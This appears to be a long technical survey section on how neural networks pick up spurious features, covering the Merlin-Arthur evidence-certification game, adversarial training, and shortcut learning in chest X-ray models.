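Networks don't always learn the spurious feature before the real one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on artificial data that let them vary the complexity of both features. When both consisted of simple parts that build up to harder ones, the network learned them at the same time. Methods that rely on the spurious feature being learned first can then fail completely. An opponent that can show the spurious feature alone shouldn't need this order, though Qiu and colleagues didn't test one.

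They also found that the network learned the real feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. With unlimited fresh data, the network eventually learned the real feature perfectly even when the two features agreed in 99% of examples, but it still kept the spurious feature in its internal representation.

### Detecting a shortcut in the first epochs

Early reliance leaves a trace in the network's outputs, and finding it doesn't take an adversary. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analysed the first steps of training in a two-layer network. Apart from a shared constant and small errors, the real feature of class $c$ and a spurious feature $s$ contribute the following to the output after $t$ steps:

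$$\text{real: } \lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\,t, \qquad \text{spurious: } \lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}\,t .$$

Here $\lVert v\rVert$ is the strength of a feature, $n$ is the number of examples, $n_c$ is the size of class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature in class $c$ and in the other class, $c'$.

For the 2,000 cow and camel photos, a cow's shape contributes $1000/2000 = 0.5$ per step if both features have a strength of 1. Grass contributes $(990-10)/2000 = 0.49$ and sand $-0.49$. A cow on grass therefore moves towards "cow" at a rate of 0.99, and a cow on sand at only 0.01. The two groups soon separate, and the gap is visible without group labels. But there is no gap at $t=0$, because it results from the network's reliance on the background.

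The SPARE method trains a network briefly, clusters its outputs within each class, and then samples the small clusters more often. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In the coloured digits dataset, 99.5% of the digits in each class had a matching colour. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and a nearby object.

| Dataset | Epoch of detection | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | SPARE | Group DRO with true groups |
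|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 2 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 83.0 | 78.5 |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 62.6 | 83.1 | 91.6 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 1 | 47.7 | 81.5 | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 28.4 | 55.8 | 76.9 | 75.2 |

These results show that one or two epochs can be enough to find the groups. But Yang, Gan and colleagues used validation groups to choose the epoch, so someone already knew the shortcut. Except on the digits, the networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so they had started learning before the first epoch.

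A further experiment avoids both problems. Yang, Gan and colleagues trained a network from scratch on Restricted ImageNet, a set of nine broad classes with no known shortcut, and examined the clusters after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. At epoch 8, the insect photos in one cluster visibly had green leaves in common, and the network was misclassifying many frogs as insects. Heatmaps showed that an ordinarily trained network still relied on the leaves at the end of training. With the clusters rebalanced, accuracy on frogs in the minority group rose from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%.

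This is the best evidence here that someone can expose an unsuspected shortcut during training. But the network was already much more confident about one insect cluster than the other, so exposure did not come before reliance.

### An opponent present from the first step

Morgana could join at the start instead of after Arthur's solo training. Whether this would change what Arthur learns first depends on where the correlation comes from. Suppose Arthur gives all three answers a probability of one third. Merlin's loss then pushes Arthur's score for "cow" up by $(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac23$ for each cow photo from which Merlin sends grass, and Morgana's loss pushes it down by $\gamma\cdot\tfrac13$ for each camel photo from which she sends grass. With $\gamma=0.75$, the 990 cows on grass push the score up by a total of 165, and the 10 camels on grass push it down by 2.5. Arthur therefore starts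 to associate grass with cows, even if Morgana sends grass whenever she can.

The boat code is different because every island photo contains sea. With equal numbers of boats and islands, each pair of photos raises the score for "boat" by 0.17 and lowers it by 0.25, so the code can't develop if both suppliers send sea. Introducing Morgana early might well stop the model from learning a correlation created by selection, but she has far too few exceptions to do the same for grass.

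None of these works experimentally tests that prediction with an evidence supplier. The closest direct evidence comes from perturbation-based adversarial training, where the opponent slightly alters the input. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) study images made of patches. A few patches carry a strong feature, and many carry a weak one that a small alteration can erase. Both features are genuinely predictive, so the weak one is fragile but not spurious in the sense used here.

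Ordinary training mainly learns the weak feature because so many patches contain it. Li and Li prove that even with an opponent present from random initialization, the network begins by learning the weak feature. The opponent's alteration is proportional to the network's sensitivity, so at first it changes almost nothing. Once the network relies heavily on the weak feature, the opponent can erase it, and the network stops learning it further. The strong feature survives the attack and becomes the main feature the network uses.

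A simulation tested this with one strong patch of strength 2 and 15 weak patches of strength 1. The opponent could change each value by up to 1.2, enough to erase a weak patch but not the strong one. Until about epoch 150, when the network switched from the weak patches to the strong one, it classified every unaltered test image correctly and every attacked one incorrectly. The opponent changed which feature the network relied on at the end of training, but not which it learned first.

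The proof covers only an opponent that takes a single step in proportion to the model's sensitivity. An opponent that always made the largest change allowed might erase the weak feature as soon as the model began to rely on it, so the order may not hold for every form of adversarial training. The opponent in the proof can also attack the weak feature in every image, which Morgana can't do with grass.

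Even altering the input doesn't always stop a model from relying on a simple feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which a simple and a complex feature both predicted the label perfectly. In one dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a photo of a car or truck. The networks relied only on the simple feature, and adversarial training did not fix this.

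### Tracing a finished model's mistakes to its training images

Exposure before deployment is easier, because the model is finished and the tester can take time to examine it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, start from a test image and look for the parts of the training images that shaped the model's answer. They first compare how the model's weights $\theta$ would change to reduce its loss $\mathcal L$ on a training image $z$ and on the test image $z'$:

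$$S(z,z') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal L(z),\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal L(z')\big) .$$

A positive score means that further training on $z$ should help with $z'$, and a negative score means that it should hurt. A heatmap of the training image then shows how $S$ would change if each pixel changed slightly.

The maps were tested by keeping only the top 20% of pixels in helpful training images and taking one more training step on each image. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. With a random 20% of pixels, it rose by 0.083.

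In one experiment, training photos of sheep had a red square in the corner, and the model learned to use it. The model then misclassified many sheep without a square as cows. An ordinary heatmap of one such test photo highlighted the sheep, since the photo had no square. The new method led to a training photo of a sheep with a square, and that photo's heatmap marked the square.

Bacha and George measured this more systematically on dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They put a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the dog training images, in 17 steps, and trained a new network each time. When they added the patch to test photos of ships, the networks classified fewer of them correctly as the patch became more common in training. Accuracy on dogs without the patch stayed high until nearly every training dog had one.

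For each of the 17 networks, they took five patched ships and traced each to the ten training images that counted most against the correct answer. The more common the patch had been in training, the more of the strongest heatmap pixels fell inside it. Five ships per network is a small sample, but the heatmaps tracked the networks' growing reliance on the patch.

Morgana could not have found this patch, because it never appears on a ship or an automobile in the training data. Training feature attribution can find a feature that always predicts the right label in training, but it needs a test image on which the shortcut fails. The experimenters, who knew about the patch, made such images for the ships. A tester without that knowledge might more easily come across an image like the misclassified sheep, but only if the test set includes sheep without the square.

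## How strong must the opponent be, and of what kind?

If Morgana never fools Arthur, she may have had nothing to exploit, or she may have searched badly. Misleading evidence may also be concentrated in so few inputs that it hardly affects the error rate. The precision theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues accounts for a poor search through the relative success rate $\alpha$, and for concentrated evidence through the asymmetric feature correlation $\kappa$.

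### Fish, fruit and features that are informative only as a set

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate $\kappa$ with 14 images of six different fish and six different fruits.

| Class | Images with one item | Image with many items |
|---|---|---|
| One fish or many fruits | six, each with a different fish | one, with all six fruits |
| One fruit or many fish | six, each with a different fruit | one, with all six fish |

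Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur chooses the class that matches what he receives. This strategy fails only on the two crowded images, which are also the only ones Morgana can use to fool Arthur. Completeness and soundness are therefore both 6/7, or about 86%. But any particular fish, say a trout, appears in one image of each class, so its precision is only 0.5.

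To calculate $\kappa$, take the set of all fish. The trout is in one of the six first-class images that contain a fish, and in the only second-class image that does. The ratio of these shares is $1/(1/6) = 6$. For a feature $z$ from a set $F$, the general formula is

$$\kappa_l(z,F)=\frac{P_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{-l}}[\,z\subseteq x \mid x\in F^*\,]}{P_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{l}}[\,z\subseteq x \mid x\in F^*\,]} ,$$

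where $F^*$ is the set of inputs that contain at least one feature from $F$, $\mathcal{D}_l$ covers the inputs of class $l$, and $\mathcal{D}_{-l}$ covers those of the other class. For each input of class $l$ in $F^*$, the definition takes the feature with the highest ratio and then averages over the inputs. The dataset's $\kappa$ is the largest average that any class and any set $F$ can produce.

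Wäldchen and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ can't exceed the number of features in a single input, which is six here if each fish or fruit counts as one feature. For rectangular cutouts of a fixed size, the limit is roughly the number of pixels. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, $\kappa$ can grow exponentially. In their example, one class contains an all-red image and the other contains every image with exactly $m$ red pixels. With 20 pixels and $m=10$, the second class has 184,756 images, each sharing a different feature with the all-red one.

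### What the two numbers do to the guarantee

The relative success rate compares the two suppliers only where Morgana has a fair chance. Let $F_l^*$ be the inputs that contain a feature Merlin has used to convince Arthur of class $l$. Then

$$\alpha=\min_l \frac{P_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{-l}}[\,A(\widehat{M}(x))=l \mid x\in F_l^*\,]}{P_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{l}}[\,A(M(x))=l \mid x\in F_l^*\,]} .$$

Suppose Merlin convinces Arthur on 90% of the boat photos that contain such a feature, and Morgana convinces him that an island is a boat on 18% of the island photos that contain such a feature. If the figures are the same for the other class, $\alpha$ is 0.2.

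The guarantee depends on $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ only through the ratio $\kappa/\alpha$. With this Morgana and $\kappa=1$, the ratio is 5. The table shows the ratio's effect for two equally common classes, when the completeness and soundness errors are both 0.1 or both 0.01.

| $\kappa/\alpha$ | Guaranteed precision, errors of 0.1 | Information (bits) | Guaranteed precision, errors of 0.01 | Information (bits) |
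|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.37 | none | 0.90 | 0.53 |

With errors of 0.1 and a ratio of 5, the adjusted soundness error is 0.5, and the guarantee is

$$1-0.1-\frac{0.5}{0.9+0.5}\approx 0.54 .$$

At a ratio of 6, the guarantee is no better than chance. If the error rates are only 0.01, it stays better than chance at much higher ratios, so an auditor who doesn't know the ratio should require very low error rates.

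For the fish and fruit, the theorem guarantees a precision of 0.36, and the true value is 0.5. With $n$ fish and $n$ fruits instead of six of each, the guarantee is $\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{n+1}$, which approaches the true value as $n$ grows. A loose proof therefore doesn't fully explain why the guarantee is weak at high $\kappa$.

### Why a high correlation may be hard to exploit

Wäldchen and colleagues can't confirm that a realistic dataset has a low $\kappa$, but they conjectured that Merlin would struggle to exploit a high one. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) proved a version of this conjecture by linking the task to a known hard problem about networks.

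In that problem, densest-$k$-subgraph, the task is to choose $k$ points in a network with as many lines among them as possible. For $k=3$, a triangle is better than a chain because it has three lines instead of two. Wäldchen turns any network into a dataset. Each point becomes an input outside the class, and each line becomes two inputs inside it. The two inputs from a line share an honest feature that occurs in no other input, so its precision is 1. They also share a deceptive feature that occurs in the two outside inputs for the line's endpoints, so its precision is 0.5.

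Merlin and Arthur collude to use as many deceptive features as they can while still scoring well. The required completeness is so high that Arthur must accept everything Merlin sends. The required soundness lets Morgana fool Arthur on at most $k$ outside inputs. Merlin can therefore use a line's deceptive feature only if both ends of the line are among $k$ chosen points, so the most deceptive strategy corresponds to choosing the $k$ points with the most lines between them.

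Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best choice for every network, so none can find the most deceptive strategy for every dataset. Under a further unproved assumption, the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, no such algorithm can even guarantee a result within a factor of about $m^{1/8}$ of the greatest possible deception, where $m$ is the number of features.

That factor grows slowly and, ignoring constants, is only 10 for 100 million features. If the most deceptive strategy lowers average precision by 0.5, the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that always lowers it by 0.05. In that case, the loss estimated from completeness and soundness might be only about one in 100 million. Wäldchen acknowledges this gap and says the results don't yet rule out deception.

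The proof also concerns the hardest datasets, and typical ones may be easier. Wäldchen points out that classification is NP-hard in the worst case, yet trained networks do it well. In the fish and fruit data, the deceptive strategy is obvious. To work, a deceptive strategy also has to carry over from the training data to the test data. The proof assumes a perfect Morgana, so it helps with $\kappa$ but not with $\alpha$.

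### Missed attacks make the certificate look better

When Morgana overlooks an attack, the measured soundness error falls and the guarantee appears to rise. In the blog post on the method of Deiseroth and colleagues, Parcalabescu argues that approximate suppliers only make the bound more conservative. This is true of Merlin, since overlooking good evidence lowers completeness and therefore the guarantee, but it is not true of Morgana.

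We can check this with the boat code, where sea and sky have a true precision of 0.5, completeness is 100%, and $\kappa$ is 1. In the table, only the rate at which Morgana finds the attack varies.

| Photos on which Morgana finds the attack | Measured soundness | True $\alpha$ | Guarantee with the true $\alpha$ | Guarantee if someone assumes $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
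| Half | 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The theorem is correct in every row, but only if someone knows $\alpha$, which Turan and colleagues say can't generally be estimated from data. An auditor who has a poor search procedure and assumes $\alpha=1$ would certify a worthless code as nearly perfect evidence.

Parcalabescu's claim is partly right under the post's abstention-only rule for soundness. If Morgana fails to hide the deciding sentence, Arthur answers correctly and the rule counts this against him, so the score is too low. But she can also hide the misleading sentence along with the deciding one, which makes it easy for Arthur to abstain, so the score is too high.

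Parcalabescu also reports that AtMan, the program that ranks the sentences, gave results close to those of an exhaustive search over all selections. This is better support, because a Morgana who finds every attack has an $\alpha$ of at least 1. But the comparison presumably used short documents, because an exhaustive search is infeasible for long ones.

$\alpha$ can shrink quickly when Morgana searches at random. If only one of an input's $K$ features would fool Arthur, a Morgana who tries $n$ of them at random finds it with probability about $n/K$ (the formula in Wäldchen and colleagues inverts this fraction). The census table has 3,432 possible sets of seven columns, so 34 attempts would find the right one with probability about 1%.

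Turan and colleagues give both suppliers the same algorithm and treat this as heuristic evidence that $\alpha$ isn't tiny. But one supplier's task can still be much harder than the other's, as another example from Wäldchen and colleagues shows. Suppose images in one class have exactly ten lit pixels, whose brightness adds up to a fixed total. Each of these images has a partner in the other class with the same ten pixels among many other lit ones.

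Merlin sends the ten lit pixels for the first class and any eleven lit pixels for the second. Arthur checks the total of the ten or the count of the eleven and is always right, although each set of ten occurs in both classes. To fool him, Morgana has to search a crowded image for ten pixels that add up to the required total, which is a version of the NP-hard subset sum problem. The computational difficulty that prevents Merlin from exploiting $\kappa$ can therefore also protect him from being exposed by Morgana.

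Even a perfect opponent can fail if Arthur sees both suppliers' evidence together, as a judge does in a debate. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a chain of number pairs, (3, 2), (3, 4), (5, 4), (5, 6) and so on, that alternate between two classes. Apart from the ends of the chain, every number occurs once in each class, so a single number does not indicate the class. Merlin sends the smaller number of a pair, and Arthur chooses the largest pair that fits everything he has received. For (3, 4), Merlin sends 3, and Arthur correctly prefers (3, 4) to (3, 2). If Morgana adds the 4, she only confirms his answer. If Arthur instead judges each piece separately, the best scheme of this kind has completeness and soundness errors of one third.

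### From pixels to concepts

Morgana's and Merlin's searches both get harder as inputs get larger. Turan and colleagues compared the pixel-based game with their concept-based version. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, ImageNet-1k has larger ones in 1,000, and COCOLogic has photographs whose classes follow logical rules. The CLEVR-Hans scenes used here contain no shortcuts. All figures are percentages, and each cell for a game gives completeness, then soundness.

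| Dataset | Ordinary image network, accuracy | Nonlinear model on concepts without the game, accuracy | Pixel game | Concept game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 79.3 | 15.3 / 96.3 | 83.3 / 99.99 |
| ImageNet-1k | 76.0 | 69.0 | 35.1 / 99.7 | 67.0 / 99.9 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 70.1 | 42.6 / 97.7 | 75.4 / 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 96.6 / 99.99 | 98.9 / 100 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.6 / 99.9 | 97.9 / 100 |

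The pixel game works well on the simple scenes and badly on photographs, although its soundness stays above 96% throughout. Arthur can raise soundness without better evidence by answering "don't know" more often, and if he always does so, he is never wrong. If an Arthur with 90% completeness and 80% soundness starts abstaining at random half the time, his completeness falls to 45% and his soundness rises to 90%. With $\kappa$, $\alpha$ and $B$ at 1, the guaranteed precision falls from 0.72 to 0.27.

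In a two-class problem, the pixel game's CIFAR-100 figures would give a precision bound below zero, which guarantees nothing. The concept game's figures would give a bound of at least 0.83 precision, and even $\kappa/\alpha=5$ would barely lower that bound because the soundness error is so small.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving from pixels to concepts. On CIFAR-100, the pixel suppliers could send only 32 of 1,024 pixels, and a person would struggle to recognize anything from so few. On ImageNet-1k, they could send about 2% of the image. The concept suppliers could send 32 concepts from a vocabulary of 10,000, detected by a model pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images. The pixel game on photographs also used a smaller classifier than the ordinary network in the table. Most of the concept game's advantage on CIFAR-100 probably comes from the pretrained concepts,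 since a model using similar concepts without the game reached 79.3%.

Turan and colleagues also state that their soundness figures measure robustness to the Morgana they trained, not to every choice of concepts. There are about $10^{92}$ ways to choose 32 concepts from 10,000. A soundness of 99.99% means one neural network rarely found a misleading choice, and a stronger search might find more.

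Using concepts doesn't remove the uncertainty about $\kappa$ either. Turan and colleagues argue that $\kappa$ can't exceed the number of active concepts in an input. That follows from the limit on features per input if each concept counts as a feature. But Merlin sends a combination, and in the CLEVR-Hans scenes he can choose 12 of 64 entries in more than three trillion ways. If each combination counts as a feature, the limit is far too high to be useful.

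### An opponent that alters the input

Wäldchen and colleagues liken Morgana to the opponent in perturbation-based adversarial training, because neither hiding part of an object nor making a tiny change to the input should change the object's class. But Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that an opponent that alters inputs can make a model rely more on spurious features.

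Their theory uses a linear model. The output is $Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W$, where $X$ is a set of normally distributed features and $W$ is noise. The true weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ are zero on the spurious features, which are only correlated with the core ones. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize the squared error after an opponent has added the worst change $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$. Moayeri and colleagues show that

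$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

The opponent therefore acts as a penalty on the weights, and the norm $p$, which measures the size of a change, determines which weights are penalized lightly.

Suppose an animal's shape and its background always agree in training, so a model can use either. The table shows how far an opponent with a budget of 1 can move the output of three models that make identical predictions on unaltered photos. In the last column, the background's values are three times as large as the shape's, so a weight of one third is enough to produce the same predictions.

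| What the budget limits | All weight on shape | Equal weight on shape and background | All weight on a background three times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes ($\ell_1$) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Length of the change ($\ell_2$) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits, the model is safer if it also uses the background, because the opponent has to divide its allowed change among more features. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, changing one feature doesn't reduce how much the opponent can change the others, so the background helps only if its values are larger. Simulations with two core and three spurious features showed the same pattern. When Moayeri and colleagues then disrupted the correlation, performance fell more for models with access to all five features than for models restricted to the core ones.

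They also examined 20 image networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against such opponents, ten with an $\ell_2$ limit and ten with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. With random backgrounds, nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks of the same design, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks did. In relative terms, one $\ell_2$ network lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while its ordinary counterpart lost 9.7%.

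On Waterbirds, with a new last layer fitted to each network, the accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones in all ten $\ell_2$ cases and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ cases. These networks were trained against an opponent only on ImageNet, so the result concerns the features they learned there.

Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. With the largest $\ell_2$ budget, one network's ImageNet accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% without adversarial training. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each network's accuracy on changed images by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same for all networks on images with blur or noise, which affect object and background alike. It was lower for the adversarially trained networks on photos of household objects in unusual settings. Those photos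 also show the objects at unusual angles and rotations, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

The evidence is fairly strong for $\ell_2$ opponents, and five further network designs gave the same result. It is mixed for $\ell_\infty$ opponents, which sometimes seemed to reduce reliance on the background. The theory doesn't explain those cases. It also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which a cube and its colour do not.

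A shortcut can even produce high accuracy under attack. Moayeri and colleagues gave small photographs a slight red or green tint that correlated with the class, then trained networks on them without an opponent. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test photos had the same correlation.

Later theory helps explain when an opponent instead discourages a weak feature. In Li and Li's 2024 proof, the opponent could erase only the weak feature. This fits the role of scale in the linear model, but it doesn't directly test the finding about backgrounds.

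The masked opponent that Heo and colleagues proposed in 2023 avoids the problem in another way. In the linear model, an opponent that can change only the spurious features $S$ adds the penalty $\epsilon\lVert\theta_S\rVert_q$, which applies only to the spurious weights. The model is then penalized for using the background but not for using shape, though someone has to mark the background first.

Morgana needs no such mark, and Arthur has less reason to protect himself with extra features. When she hides the cow in the image game, he can answer "don't know" without loss, so he doesn't need the grass as a second source of evidence. But this doesn't reduce any reliance on grass that he already has.

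## What medical imaging shows

Chest X-rays contain many features that accompany a diagnosis without determining it, such as effects of the hospital's equipment, the patient's posture, and the tubes and wires used in treatment. Researchers have sometimes discovered such a spurious feature only after a model had come to rely on it, whereas they knew from the start that grass was the spurious feature in pictures of cows. X-rays are therefore a more realistic test of whether an opponent can expose spurious features, although most of the opponents tried on them still had to be told what to look for.

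### Hospitals that a network can recognize

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the criteria for labeling possible cases as pneumonia were also looser there.

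A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861, because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two systems' X-rays with pneumonia and only 20% of those without.

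Another network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of the X-rays from these two systems. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but it wasn't necessary. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error. The researchers noticed only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with inverted colours.

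To isolate the effect of the correlation, they assembled cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two systems varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
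| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive, the networks did better at familiar hospitals and worse at the new one. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the gap between the last two columns is significant in every unbalanced cohort.

### COVID-19 detectors and perfect correlations

Many early COVID-19 detectors were trained on images in which every positive case came from one source and every negative case from another, so a model could separate them by source instead of by signs of disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites, and the negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their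 predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

Heatmaps often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues altered images to test whether such features affected the predictions. When they gave a COVID-negative X-ray the kind of side marker common in positive ones, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image, where a difference in posture would put it, also raised the odds.

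They also used an adversarial method that doesn't require a list of suspected features. A generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Here, the generator learned to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, where real signs of disease would appear, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the image borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes included most of what the detectors used. Unlike Morgana, this generator can reveal a feature that perfectly predicts the class in the training data, because it can learn any difference between the classes. A person still has to decide which differences are medically relevant.

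Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut too. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative cases in the same way in both of their datasets, so a network relying on positioning in one would keep some of its accuracy when tested on the other. Removing everything outside the lungs is not enough either. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks still learned to recognize an image's source after researchers cropped the image to the lungs and removed several known confounders.

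One way to find such features before training a diagnostic model is to test the dataset itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that each detect a single image property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive cases from the negative ones, that property is correlated with the diagnosis. Sharpness and contrast were correlated with the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method covers only the properties for which someone has built a detective.

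### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but a patient who has one no longer needs the diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examined a network trained on 112,120 NIH X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

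A radiologist found the problem by reviewing the network's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. A simple clustering program came close to finding it automatically. It grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features and identified one cluster with many errors and one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same program didn't produce a meaningful separation.

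Drains are a harder problem than hospital tokens because their correlation with the diagnosis can hold at every hospital. A model that relies on drains might pass an external test and still miss untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

### An opponent that knows what to look for

The adversarial method with the longest record in medical imaging is *gradient reversal*. One network turns an image into a short list of numbers, its features, and predicts the disease from them. A second network tries to recover a named attribute, such as the patient's sex, from the same features. The training program improves the second network in the usual way, but reverses the sign of its gradient before passing it back to the first. Any adjustment that would have made the attribute easier to recover therefore makes it harder. For a disease loss $\ell_{\text{disease}}$ and an attribute loss $\ell_{\text{attribute}}$,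 the first network minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{disease}} - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{attribute}} ,$$

while the second minimizes $\ell_{\text{attribute}}$.

This opponent removes reliance on a feature that people have already identified. It needs a label for that feature on each training image it uses, and it can't detect that the real problem is a metal token.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared gradient reversal with several alternatives on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, and the test images reversed this correlation. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the features used for diagnosis, where 50% is chance.

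| Method | AUC with the correlation reversed | Sex recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.64 | 69 |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 0.72 | 61 |
| Rebalancing the four groups | 0.84 | 67 |
| Penalty on mutual information | 0.85 | 52 |
| Penalty on distance correlation, and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54 |

Both penalties in the last two rows keep the disease features statistically independent of a separate set of features that encode sex. Rebalancing, which just repeats images from the rare groups, did almost as well as these penalties. It did far better than gradient reversal, although rebalancing and gradient reversal left about the same amount of information about sex in the features. On eye scans with an artificial image defect as the shortcut, gradient reversal scored 0.93 and rebalancing 0.90, but the results varied too much between runs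 to rank the two.

A simple calculation suggests one reason for the weak result on X-rays. Suppose the features contained only the correct diagnosis. In the training data, the opponent could still infer the patient's sex correctly 95% of the time, so the loss would penalize the network for information about the disease. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.4, features that contain no information give a lower loss than a perfect diagnosis. Rebalancing removes this conflict because the diagnosis then reveals nothing about sex.

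If the attribute correlates perfectly with the diagnosis, hiding the attribute also hides the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues likewise point out that methods that stop a network from recognizing an image's source can't work when the source and the diagnosis always coincide. This opponent therefore has the same limit as Morgana, even though someone has specified which feature it should attack.

*MIMM-X (2025)* extends the approach to several attributes at once. In tests on CheXpert with planted correlations for both sex and age, its method and rebalancing removed the most information about those attributes. The paper leaves finding unknown correlations to future work.

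### Using the opponent as a test

Gradient reversal can also help show whether a model uses a shortcut. This is difficult in medicine because an attribute such as age may be a legitimate clue. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if that use affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

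In one test for shortcut learning, researchers train many versions of a model. Some use gradient reversal to suppress information about age, while others use the ordinary gradient to strengthen it. For each version, they measure how well another classifier can estimate age from the features and how much the model's error rates change with age. If versions with less information about age are consistently fairer, the model probably uses age as a shortcut.

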